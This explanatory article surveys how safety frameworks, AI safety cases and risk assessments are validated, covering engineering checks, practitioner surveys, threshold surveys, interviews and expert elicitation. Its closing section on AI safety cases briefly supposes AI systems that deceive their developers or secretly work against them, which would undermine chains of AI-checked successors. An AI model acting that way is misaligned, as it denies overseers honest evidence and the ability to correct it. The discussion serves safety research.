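# How safety assessment frameworks and assurance arguments are validated

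## Safety frameworks, assurance arguments and what validating them means

A safety framework sets out how an organisation will assess risk, which results will trigger action and what that action will be. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish such frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases are older than safety frameworks and are common in nuclear power, aviation and the railways. Both depend heavily on people's judgement in choosing thresholds, listing dangers and deciding when tests are good enough. Validating a framework or safety case means finding out whether those judgements deserve trust.

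### Policy and argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety frameworks from safety cases by what they cover. A framework is an organisation-wide policy that applies to every frontier system the developer builds. It names dangerous capabilities, sets the thresholds above which further measures apply, and describes how the developer will measure those capabilities and what it might do about them. A safety case covers a single system in a single "operational context", which is roughly who can use the system and how. The developer writes it before a major decision such as a release. An internal or external reviewer examines it before it goes to the decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator. The system is assumed to be unsafe unless the safety case shows otherwise.

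Safety cases grew out of energy, petrochemicals and transport. Companies in those industries used to assure safety by following design rules, until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised the suspicion that following rules did not make them examine the safety of their own plants. A safety case therefore has to be about an outcome, and showing that the recommended tests were run is not enough, however good the tests are.

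A developer can build a safety case on its framework by arguing that a new model stays below every threshold in it. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must also explain why a system below those thresholds is safe enough. A badly chosen threshold therefore weakens every safety case that relies on it.

### The parts of an assurance argument

An assurance argument is structured reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system has some required property. When that property is safety, the argument and its evidence together are called a safety case. The main claim is at the top, the sub-claims that together are meant to imply it are below, and the evidence for each sub-claim is at the bottom.

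A hypothetical company wants to release a chat assistant. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that gives novices more than 10 percentage points of uplift on a set of biology laboratory tasks. Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to do something, usually something harmful. The company might argue for release as follows.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
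|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The assistant, as offered on the company's website for the next year, poses no unacceptable risk of helping someone cause a biological disaster | Sub-claims A to D |
| Sub-claim A | Laboratory help to novices is the only serious way in which the assistant could contribute | A two-day workshop with six biologists |
| Sub-claim B | Uplift is below 10 points | A trial in which 40% of novices with the assistant finished the tasks, against 36% without it |
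| Sub-claim C | Uplift below 10 points leaves the risk acceptable | The opinions of nine experts |
| Sub-claim D | The company will notice and respond if uplift rises after release | A written monitoring procedure |

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a frontier model has the same structure, and its details show how much a full version must specify. They define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument holds only within a margin that allows for some further training and a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. Once the system has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not say that such a case would be sound.

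### Where the faults can lie

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, list 78 flaws in quantitative risk assessment, the practice of calculating how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. They took the flaws from standards, academic critiques, published peer reviews and their own work as reviewers, and sorted them into four levels. An assessment at the lowest level is so poorly documented that nobody can reconstruct how the assessors reached their result. At the highest level, the only remaining disagreements are ones that current science cannot settle. The list concerns industrial plant and aircraft, but most of it also applies to the chat assistant, whose argument could fail in five places.

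A parameter is any value that a framework or risk model needs as input, such as the 10-point threshold. Nine other experts might have set that threshold at 3 points, or 30. Rae and colleagues are also wary of estimates that fall just on the safe side of a target, because knowing the target can bias the estimate towards it.

*The list of hazards.* Sub-claim A is false if the assistant could also help an experienced biologist solve a problem that has delayed their work for months. No test can prove that a list of hazards is complete, though finding one omission disproves it. The designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Modelling suggested that 15.7 metres was credible, and a wave of about 14 metres caused the accident.

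The reasoning in an assurance argument can be flawed even when all the sub-claims are true, because together they may not establish the main claim. Rae and colleagues once came across an estimate of 10⁻⁷² for the probability that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently of one another. If each bolt has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, that assumption gives 10⁻⁷², but a single cause, such as a bad batch of steel, could break all twelve together.

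The evidence may come from a trial that the company ran on an earlier version of the assistant, or with novices who did not know how to get good answers out of it. Such mismatches are common in engineering. Rae and colleagues describe finding errors in an assessment and then learning that the designers had already fixed the problem, which left little confidence in the rest of the analysis.

Sub-claim D assumes that people can carry out the procedure, which requires staff with the time and access to do the monitoring. One report that Rae and colleagues reviewed classed a hazard as acceptable because of a mitigation described in another section. However, that section stated that the engineers had abandoned the mitigation because of technical problems, and proposed no replacement.

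In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Engineers have methods for searching an argument for defeaters and for quantifying the confidence that remains.

### Validity, reliability, calibration and feasibility

Validity is the degree to which an assessment measures what it is meant to measure, or serves the decision it is used for. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or one assessor at different times, reach the same result. Calibration is the degree to which an assessor's stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Feasibility is whether the people who must apply a framework can do so with the time, data, access and skill they have.

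An assessment can have one of these qualities and lack another. Suppose that five assessors study the company's trial and all conclude that the assistant is below the threshold. Their reliability is perfect, but they are all wrong, because the novices in the trial had only one hour with the assistant. A determined person would have weeks, and the uplift would then be 25 points. A sixth assessor with the same trial results would very likely have made the same mistake. Now suppose that five other assessors estimate the uplift at 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 points. Their average is exactly right, but a company that hires only one of them could get an estimate that is 20 points too high or too low, depending on which one it hires.

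Rae and colleagues draw a rule from this. If the same method gives very different results in different hands, the spread puts a limit on how accurate it can be, so a study of reliability can refute a claim of accuracy. It cannot confirm one. (When several teams assessed the same chemical plants, their estimates often differed by a factor of more than a thousand.)

Calibrated estimates can also be uninformative. An assessor who gives each of 100 systems a 10% chance of a serious incident is perfectly calibrated if ten of them have one, but the estimates don't help decide which ten to hold back. Feasibility matters too. A two-year trial with novices might be the most valid measure of uplift possible, but it would finish too late to be useful for a model that its developer replaces after eight months. A one-page checklist is quick to complete but has little validity.

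How accurate an assessment must be depends on what people use it for. If an aircraft system may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour and the estimate is 8 × 10⁻⁷, an underestimate of more than 2 × 10⁻⁷ could lead to approval of an unsafe system. A much cruder analysis could still help engineers find a weak component. Rae and colleagues therefore judge quantitative risk assessment against separate claims. They reject the claim that its totals are accurate enough to compare with a target. They also consider a weaker claim, that putting numbers on risk improves safety more than similar work without numbers. They call this plausible but untested, since practitioners believe it but nobody has run the controlled comparison. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), a book on the scientific basis of the practice, reaches a similar view from three cases, including the siting of a liquefied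 gas plant. It concludes that assessments do not generally meet the criteria of reliability and validity, and that how far they do depends on the aim of the assessment and the notion of risk behind it.

### Three checks from engineering

Engineers have three established ways of checking a risk analysis. In a reality check, they compare it with the accidents and disturbances that similar installations have had. In a benchmark, they compare it with a parallel analysis of the same installation. In a peer review, technical experts examine it. Much of this goes back to the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas had analysts independently study the same object with two common methods of finding hazards, then compared the results with those of other methods and with actual accidents. The analyses produced much information useful for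 preventing accidents but missed some contributors to them, partly because both methods guide the analyst's search without making it exhaustive.

Suokas and Pyy carried out a larger reality check in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They tested the four methods against 51 incidents collected from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. According to Rae and colleagues, they found significant gaps between the hazards that analysts had identified and those that appeared in operation. Analysts did best on physical failures and worst on management and design problems.

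*Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) applies all three checks to the "risk barometer", a method that updates the estimated risk of an offshore oil installation as conditions change. Its developers wanted a practicable method, because earlier ones needed input data that operators found hard to supply. The case was a pipe that sand in the oil can wear away. For the reality check, the researchers searched accident databases and reports. They found that corrosion was the main failure mechanism in 36% of one set of offshore pipeline failures, and that sand had directly caused a gas leak on a Norwegian platform in 2013. These findings confirm that the danger is real, but they don't show that the barometer estimates the risk accurately.

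For the benchmark, the researchers ran the barometer and an established method over a simulated 25-year life of the installation. The two risk curves rose and fell together, though the barometer gave more cautious results. Both methods drew their inputs from the same 87 simulated items, which weakens their agreement as evidence. For the peer review, the researchers acted as the reviewers themselves and went through the objectives, hazards, safety barriers, model, input values and risk index. This was useful, but it lacked the independence that peer review is meant to provide.

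The reality check fails for rare harms. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a reactor accident at one in a million per year, and the plant then runs for forty years without one. If the estimate is right, the chance of that record is 99.996%. If the true risk is a thousand times higher, the chance is still about 96%. The record barely distinguishes the two, and Rae and colleagues call evidence of this kind negligible. Supporting the estimate with 95% confidence would take about three million accident-free years, and supporting the 10⁻⁷ in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues would take about thirty million. Estimates for unprecedented harms are even harder to check, because no similar installation has a record to consult. The check can still be used for frequent events, such as the failure of a pump or a valve. Rae and colleagues found a few comparisons of this sort, from nuclear regulation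 and the space shuttle, but they cover only parts of a system and leave the estimate of total risk untested.

Assessors can still use benchmarks and peer review when the harm has never occurred, but both are weaker checks. Two teams can overlook the same hazard, and their agreement then hides the omission. Reviewers have no more experience of an unprecedented risk than the assessors do. The industry guidance that Rae and colleagues surveyed stresses expert review as the means of quality control, but they found only limited evidence that it catches flaws.

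### How often researchers validate their analyses

Even the available checks often go unused. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, observe that several industries rely on quantitative risk analysis for design and licensing, but that far less research addresses its validity. In *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Sadeghi and Goerlandt (2021) sampled 151 articles published in the journal *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019 and checked whether and how the researchers had tried to validate their models.

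Sadeghi and Goerlandt then tested whether validation was more common in some industries or countries, for some types of model, at some stages of a system's life, or for some subjects, such as reliability or resilience. They found no relationship with any of the five. The p-values ran from 0.50 to 0.60, so even if no relationship existed, differences at least as large as those they saw would appear by chance about half the time. A sample of 151 split into many categories could miss a modest effect, but it gives no evidence that one industry has solved the problem and could teach the others.

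In the thesis *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, which covers academic work and industrial practice, Sadeghi concludes that validation "is not a common practice among researchers" and that practitioners find it difficult because they lack clear guidance. To address this, Sadeghi proposes 15 tests for STPA, a widely used hazard analysis technique. The STPA specialists Sadeghi interviewed welcomed the tests as a clear guide to checking each step of an analysis, but Sadeghi accepts that the tests' usefulness in practice still needs testing.

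## Surveys and interviews with practitioners and policy experts

Researchers can check a framework by asking people who know the field, or who would have to apply the framework, what they think of it. They can do this cheaply, before anyone has used the framework and even if the harm in question has never occurred. Questionnaires gather many short answers to fixed questions, while interviews gather fewer but longer answers. Both produce opinions, whose value depends on who answers and how the researchers ask the questions.

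### Turning research papers into a questionnaire

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out to list what any framework for auditing AI robustness should cover. They went through the whole procedure, from a literature search to a revised list. Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, for example when fog blurs a camera image. A robustness test shows how a system behaves under particular conditions, whereas auditors judge whether the evidence supports a stated claim about robustness. The researchers call the items on their list "meta-requirements" because each names something an audit must deal with but leaves the method open.

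The items came from published research. A search of three academic databases and Google Scholar produced 2,890 records. Two researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, then read the 606 papers that remained and kept 88. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 for the titles and abstracts and 0.74 for the full papers, where the decisions took more judgement. After scoring the 88 papers for quality, the researchers kept 74.

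One researcher then marked the passages in those papers that were relevant to auditing, grouped them by subject and turned each group into a requirement. For example, several papers reported that making a system more robust can affect its accuracy, fairness or explainability. These passages became a single requirement that an audit should state its assumptions about such trade-offs. The researchers merged two groups if they expressed the same requirement in different words, and kept them apart if merging would have lost a separate duty or kind of evidence. A second researcher reviewed the results. The final list had 43 requirements in 16 categories.

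Owotogbe and colleagues accept that other researchers might have worded some of these differently. The limits of their search could matter more. To keep out irrelevant results, they looked only for papers that mentioned practitioners, or similar groups, together with interviews or surveys. This may have excluded technical work on robustness, and any concern that appeared only in the excluded papers would be missing from the questionnaire.

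Eight people with relevant experience tried out the questionnaire in June and July 2026. They took between 15 and 30 minutes, and some found it awkward on a phone. The researchers shortened the introduction, simplified the wording and clarified the labels, and left these eight people out of the main survey. A pilot of this size is good at finding serious wording problems. A sentence that confuses one reader in four has a 90% chance of confusing at least one of eight, but the chance is only about a third if it confuses one reader in twenty.

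For the main survey, the researchers looked for people who had contributed to relevant software projects on GitHub or whose LinkedIn profiles suggested suitable experience. They sent 1,720 invitations and received 143 responses, or about 8%. They discarded 15 as inconsistent, apparently random or meaningless, which left 128.

Most of these respondents were near the start of their careers. About 57% were aged 18 to 24, and about four in five had no more than three years' experience assessing robustness. A third had taken part in an audit or assessment of AI robustness. People with this background can say whether a requirement is clear, but they have less basis for judging whether a company could meet it or whether an audit that met all 43 requirements would catch important failures.

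### What the ratings and comments changed

Each respondent rated all 43 requirements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), which gave 5,504 ratings. Of these, 81% were agreement, 13% were neutral and 6% were disagreement. The researchers called a requirement "strongly supported" if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it, and "supported" if between 60% and 75% agreed. They called it "challenged" if its median was 3 or less and at least 30% disagreed. Respondents strongly supported 41 requirements, supported two and challenged none.

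Two requirements were rated "supported" rather than "strongly supported". One says that an audit should prioritise stakeholders by factors such as their exposure to failures and their knowledge, and 72% agreed with it. The other concerns training methods that make a model more robust, and 73% agreed. Few people opposed either requirement, but about a fifth were neutral. The training requirement had the agreement of 94 people and needed 96 to count as "strongly supported". The use of standardised metrics met the most opposition, from 14 people, but was still strongly supported because 83% agreed.

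Even in a random sample of 128 people, a result near 80% has a margin of error of about seven points. Forty of the 43 requirements are within seven points of the overall average, so their ranking by popularity means little.

The comments were more useful. Respondents wrote 586 usable ones, and about two-thirds of these (394) led the researchers to refine an existing requirement. For example, respondents accepted standard metrics and terms but did not want every auditor to have to use the same tools. Several pointed out that an auditor who can only query a system cannot support the same conclusions as one who can inspect its internal workings, so the researchers made the limits of access explicit. They also changed the requirement for continuous reassessment so that only changes that could affect the original conclusion would trigger a new assessment.

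One respondent complained of "a conflation of auditing with engineering", and the requirement on training methods is an example. The version in the table of ratings calls for applying such methods, while the final version calls for the auditor to assess whether they work. The earlier wording may partly explain the weak support, since a person can value a training method and still doubt that auditors should be the ones to apply it.

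Two respondents noticed that none of the 43 requirements dealt with parts of a system that come from another company, such as a model that the developer can use over the internet but cannot inspect. Owotogbe and colleagues checked this concern against the existing list, agreed that it was missing and added a 44th requirement. They then went back to their 74 papers and found support for it there too. The omission would have gone unnoticed if the questionnaire had asked only for ratings, because respondents could rate only what was on the list.

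The researchers did not remove or merge any requirements, though several respondents had pointed out overlaps. All the ratings apply to the wording before it was revised, and the 44th requirement has no ratings. A Delphi study, in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own, would have included another round.

### Policy experts on thresholds

Thresholds are more contentious than lists of things to audit, because they can require a company to delay a product or stop developing it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (August 2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents could skip a statement or answer "I don't know". The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024, and 166 of the 379 people invited (44%) took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged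 to a network of AI experts that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 were AI researchers from outside the network.

| Statement, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
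| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule against release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents agreed mostly on procedure. They wanted thresholds to be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable by authorities and regularly updated. They wanted different thresholds for different kinds of harm and did not want companies to set them alone. They also agreed that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23).

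Respondents disagreed most about training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation with 45 participants alongside the survey. Supporters argued that compute is measurable and lets regulators identify models before development or deployment, but 25 participants called it an imperfect proxy for risk. The survey respondents largely agreed that compute should not be the only test of whether a system is unacceptably dangerous (1.20).

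Respondents disagreed more about whether compute should at least be used to decide which systems need a closer look. Those in the private sector gave an average rating of −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The private-sector group had only about 25 members, some of whom worked at companies that such a rule could bind. Their ratings may reflect knowledge of how developers could get around the rule or an interest in avoiding it, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

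None of the 98 statements proposed a value for any threshold. Respondents gave almost the same lukewarm support to justifying a risk threshold with expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). The company with the chat assistant could cite this survey to support having a threshold for uplift, but not to choose between 3, 10 and 30 percentage points.

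Fewer people answered as the survey went on, which affects the later results. About 160 people rated each of the opening statements, but only 112 to 114 rated those in the last group. (The published counts of those who did and did not finish, 116 and 55, add up to 171, not 166.) About 116 people rated whether a company should prepare a safety case if a system exceeds a capability threshold, and their mean rating was 0.97. The mean would have been about 0.68 if the 50 or so people who gave no answer had all been neutral, and about 0.38 if they had averaged −1.

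Many of those who stopped were probably short of time, but some may have objected to the questions. Four participants criticised the fixed answers as too restrictive for anyone who rejected the survey's assumptions. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and that the survey may therefore have implied that thresholds are desirable. The many statements about compute and capabilities may also have suggested that thresholds should depend on properties of the model. In written comments, some participants questioned the use of thresholds, but nobody can tell how many others shared that doubt and had nowhere to record it.

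### How engineers gain confidence in assurance arguments

Interviews can show what people do as well as what they approve of. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. All had worked on assurance arguments for real systems, including cars, aircraft and military equipment. The researchers asked open questions about how these engineers decide whether to believe an argument's claims. Two analysts then labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic.

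All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had looked for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of an argument, and nine had used checklists, often taken from industry standards. Five described a stricter form of review in which the reviewer checks step by step whether each set of sub-claims supports the claim above it. Some engineers had reservations about review. One thought that the profession trusts it more than it should, which fits with Rae and colleagues finding only limited evidence that review catches flaws.

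Another engineer had written a safety case for each release of a product. When the team looked for defeaters for the first time, it found about 25 problems that all the earlier cases had missed, and about a dozen of them were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and it is unclear from the interview how serious the problems were. It is still more informative than a high rating for the method would be, because it describes what happened when a team used it.

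Most of the engineers opposed numerical methods, which combine judgements about the parts of an argument into a figure for confidence in the main claim. Thirteen had a negative opinion and one had a positive one. Some doubted that the methods give trustworthy results, and others doubted that people can turn what they know about a piece of evidence into a reliable number. One engineer imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident that its system would not harm anyone, and then having to defend the calculation. Several feared that managers would trust a number because it looked more scientific than it was.

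However, only two of the 19 said they had used a numerical method on a real system. One had a positive opinion, and the other's opinion was unclear. Of the 13 with a negative opinion, 11 knew of the methods but had not used them on a real system, and one had not heard of them before the interview. The interviews are therefore good evidence that the methods lack acceptance but weak evidence about how well they perform, though the engineers may well be right to distrust them.

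Diemert and colleagues also asked what prevents people from assessing confidence by any method. The most common obstacle was the extra work, which 13 engineers mentioned. A large industrial argument can have about 500 elements, and some numerical methods would need a thousand or more inputs to assess it. Twelve engineers complained of a lack of usable guidance, and ten found it hard to interpret the results of numerical methods. If a calculation gave 0.82, they would not know whether that was high enough to put the system into use, or whether raising it to 0.87 would be worth the effort. Nine worried that two assessors would reach different results.

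An earlier study, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), had somewhat different findings. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed nine, including developers, safety analysts and two assessors from a US certifying agency. The participants then rated the importance of the benefits and difficulties that had come up. The highest-rated benefits of assurance arguments were that they help people communicate and make a team think more rigorously about safety, each averaging 3.86 out of 5.

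Of seven difficulties, the engineers ranked finding their way around very large arguments as the most important, followed by keeping an argument up to date when the software changes. Problems of uncertainty and confidence came fifth. The danger that manufacturers might overlook or leave out something important, because of confirmation bias or a conflict of interest, came sixth. That danger would rank near the top for anyone who wants to know whether an argument can be trusted, but these engineers had to write, maintain or review the arguments, and their more immediate problems were the ones that made this work difficult.

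Both studies found assurance arguments useful for communication. Of the 19 engineers in the later study, 14 used the results of confidence assessments to inform managers, customers or others with an interest in the system. The findings on software tools differ. Six of the nine participants in 2018 recommended looking for better tools, while at most two of the 19 engineers mentioned tools as an obstacle. Tools may have improved since 2018, but Diemert and colleagues suggest that the engineers may have found other obstacles to assessing confidence more important. Participants in an interview study mention what comes to mind about its topic, so a problem that none of them mentions may still exist.

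Analysing interviews also involves judgement. The two analysts in the later study initially agreed on 57% of their detailed labels, and on 97% after discussion. The first figure is a better guide to whether another pair of analysts would have produced the same results, because one person can persuade the other in a discussion. As a stricter check, Cheng and colleagues had a third researcher apply their labels independently, and dropped any label with a kappa below 0.6. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but it may have removed important themes that were hard to define.

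### Whether AI developers can build convincing safety cases in time

AI specialists have much less experience of safety cases than these engineers, so researchers tend to ask them about the future, such as whether developers will be able to build convincing safety cases for catastrophic risks before AI systems can cause catastrophes. The answers depend on which catastrophe the expert has in mind.

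Joshua Clymer, a researcher who has worked on safety cases for AI, thinks that companies can already provide high assurance against some kinds of misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A company could show that skilled testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, and that it monitors black markets for ways around them and can block these before criminals benefit much. For extinction-level threats from AI far more capable than people, Clymer expected no high assurance for at least five years. Researchers disagree on how to justify the safety of such a system, and learning from repeated mistakes would be too dangerous.

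Clymer nevertheless believes that developers could become more than 90% confident in the safety of a superintelligent system. They would start with an AI system they had good reason to trust with a limited range of research. That system would help to develop and check a more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one. The argument relies on every step. If each system independently had a 99% chance of deserving trust, there would be about a 90% chance that all ten systems in a series did. If the first system were deceiving its developers, the later checks would provide little evidence of safety.

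Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic and thinks companies are unlikely to be able to make high-assurance safety cases within about four years. To do so, they would need much stronger protection against the theft of their models and better ways to deal with AI systems that secretly work against their developers. Greenblatt also doubts that companies would voluntarily slow down if they could not make such a case. Buhl and colleagues think rudimentary safety cases are already feasible but expect that safety cases for future systems will require significant research breakthroughs.

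These experts also disagree about how writing a safety case affects its writers. Clymer reports that the work improved understanding of the risks, including failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once many people use a system. Greenblatt fears that researchers whose task is to argue that a model is safe will reason towards that conclusion. The 2018 participants had raised both points about assurance arguments in general, the first as a benefit and the second as a danger.

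These are the views of a few people who have thought hard about the subject, too few to show how common each view is. Their reasons are more useful than a count would be, because other researchers can examine them. For instance, anyone who doubts Greenblatt's conclusion can look at how well companies protect their models.

### What a favourable rating shows

A high rating shows that respondents found a proposal acceptable as they understood it. Acceptance matters because people may ignore or evade a framework they reject. But a high rating is weaker evidence that the proposal is clear. Respondents to the thresholds survey gave a mean rating of 1.47 to the statement that thresholds should be "future-proof". Schuett and colleagues meant that someone should update the thresholds regularly, but they concede that the word could also mean that thresholds should survive changes in technology without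 an update, so two people could give the statement the top rating and want opposite things. A better test of clarity is to ask several people to apply a requirement to the same example and see whether they do the same thing.

Agreement with a proposal also does not show that it is feasible. Respondents in the robustness survey rated whether an audit should do certain things. A person could strongly agree that auditors should test every layer of a system and also believe that no company would pay for it. Researchers who want to know about perceived feasibility need to ask about it separately, preferably with details such as the staff, time and access the task would require. The answers would still be predictions, which a pilot on a real system could test. Estimates from people who have done similar work deserve more weight.

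A survey rating does not show that a parameter is correct. If 90% of respondents supported the company's 10-point threshold for uplift, but an increase of only 4 points were enough to make a disaster substantially more likely, the threshold would be dangerous despite their support. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise say that agreement with their requirements supports the requirements' relevance, but does not establish that using them would improve an audit or lead different auditors to the same conclusion.

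People also do not always do what they endorse. Of the 19 engineers, 16 thought that assessing confidence in an assurance argument should be mandatory or at least recommended, and 17 said that it had benefited their projects. Yet only six described using the results to help decide whether to deploy a system. Twelve said that they or their organisations prepare assurance arguments to comply with standards, regulations or contracts. This suggests that outside requirements strongly influence what engineers do, whatever they think of the practice. Researchers can get answers that better reflect what engineers do by asking about a recent project instead of general intentions, and by checking the answers against the project's documents.

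### Self-selection, leading statements and the tendency to agree

Self-selection can bias a survey because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Researchers also limit who can answer when they choose whom to invite.

| Study | Invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owotogbe and colleagues | 1,720 | 143 | 8% |
| Schuett and colleagues | 379 | 166 | 44% |
| Diemert and colleagues | 29 | 19 | 66% |
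| Cheng and colleagues | 45 | 9 | 20% |

When only 8% of the people invited to a survey respond, the answers of the rest could change any result. In the robustness survey, 92 of the 128 respondents whose answers counted agreed with the requirement on stakeholders. Depending on what the others thought, the share who agreed among all 1,720 people invited could be anywhere from 5% to 98%. These extremes are implausible, but the researchers would have to know something about the people who did not answer to rule them out. People who care about auditing were probably more likely to reply and more likely to approve of the requirements.

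A sample can still be unrepresentative despite a high response rate if the invitations were selective. The interviews with 19 engineers had the highest response rate in the table, but the researchers had invited people from their own professional networks. They could not have drawn a random sample because there is no list of everyone who works on assurance arguments. They tried to compensate by choosing people from different industries and including contacts of contacts.

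Researchers can compare people who answered a survey with those who did not on whatever they know about both groups, such as employer or experience. They can also telephone a small random sample of those who did not answer and ask two or three of the main questions. If their answers are similar to those of the people who responded, the main result becomes more credible. Inviting known critics makes it more likely that someone will raise the main objections, though it does not make the sample representative.

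Survey statements can lead respondents towards an answer by including a reason for it. One item in the thresholds survey starts from the premise that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and concludes that it should not be the sole test of unacceptable risk. Someone who rejects the premise but accepts the conclusion has no good answer. Other statements are so cautious that they are hard to reject. Few experts would probably deny that conflicts of interest "can" influence the setting of thresholds, so the high rating for that item is weak evidence of how serious they think the problem is.

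Prompting can also affect how common an opinion appears. In a 2016 questionnaire on flexible software development methods, which Diemert and colleagues compare with their own study, about 90% of practitioners considered it important to re-evaluate an assurance argument regularly. When Diemert and colleagues asked an open question about why people prepare such arguments, only six of 19 mentioned wanting a model of the system's safety that they could keep up to date. The questions were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but people readily agree that many things are important even if they would not have brought them up themselves.

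The simplest remedy is to ask about the reason and the proposal separately. Researchers can also ask whether a threshold is a suitable tool before asking how to set one, or give two random halves of the sample opposite versions of a statement. If 80% of one half agree that companies should stop development at a certain threshold, and 60% of the other half agree that they should be free to continue, much of the apparent support comes from the wording. Open questions avoid suggesting answers, which is why Diemert and colleagues preferred them to asking whether the engineers had used particular methods. However, people may forget to mention methods they have used, so the 12 engineers who mentioned defeaters are the minimum number who used them.

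Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, out of politeness or because they are tired. Owotogbe and colleagues recognise that 43 ratings could cause fatigue and that respondents may be inclined to approve of anything that promises robustness or good governance. The table of results lists all 43 items as things that an audit or its users "should" do. A respondent who ticked "agree" every time would have supported all 43, and those answers would not look inconsistent or random to whoever screened them.

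The thresholds survey is less vulnerable to this tendency because it included competing proposals that respondents could not sensibly all accept. They firmly rejected some, such as leaving thresholds to companies alone. But the results still show signs of the tendency. Respondents supported a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), yet they were neutral about a two-tier system with exactly these thresholds (0.02). They also agreed both that AI should adapt risk thresholds from other industries (0.61) and that such thresholds might not be applicable to AI (0.82). These answers can be reconciled, since some respondents may have wanted more than two tiers, and "might not" leaves room for adaptation. Still, respondents would be expected to give such answers if they judged each statement by whether it sounds sensible.

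To detect this, researchers can reverse some of the statements, so that anyone with a consistent view has to agree with some and disagree with others. They can also add a few requirements they believe are useless. If 75% of respondents support those, then 81% support for the real ones is unimpressive. Researchers can also ask respondents to pick the ten requirements they would keep if an audit could cover no more, or to divide 100 hours of an auditor's time among the requirements. Shorter questionnaires reduce fatigue, and randomizing the order of questions at least stops fatigue from always affecting the same items.

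## Structured elicitation of risk estimates from experts

A survey can show that experts want a threshold for uplift, but a company or regulator still has to choose a number. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' estimates and measuring their uncertainty. It takes experts more work than a survey because they study the same material, estimate specific quantities, give a range they expect to contain the true value, and usually reconsider after seeing others' answers. Analysts then combine the answers using a stated rule.

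### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends every expert the same questions and background material. The experts answer separately and give their reasons. The facilitator sends back a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and each expert may then change their answer. After two or three rounds, the facilitator reports the final answers and how much they still differ.

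Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous professor, or to drop an opinion without losing face. Reading one another's reasons also removes disagreements that come from misunderstanding. Suppose the company with the chat assistant asks six biologists how much uplift novices would get from using it for a month. Five say about 12 percentage points. The sixth says 60, because they thought the question was about the total share of novices who would finish the tasks. They will probably notice the mistake when they read the other answers. But the procedure can also produce false agreement, if an expert with a good reason for an unusual answer moves towards the middle because everyone else gave a similar answer.

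The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first investigates the question alone and makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the estimates and the reasons for them, often in a video call with a facilitator. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and analysts aggregate the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and test reasoning, and the experts do not have to reach agreement.

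For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. In many other methods, experts give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and people tend to make such ranges too narrow. The protocol's developers argue that experts judge their uncertainty better if they choose the range first and then say how confident they are in it.

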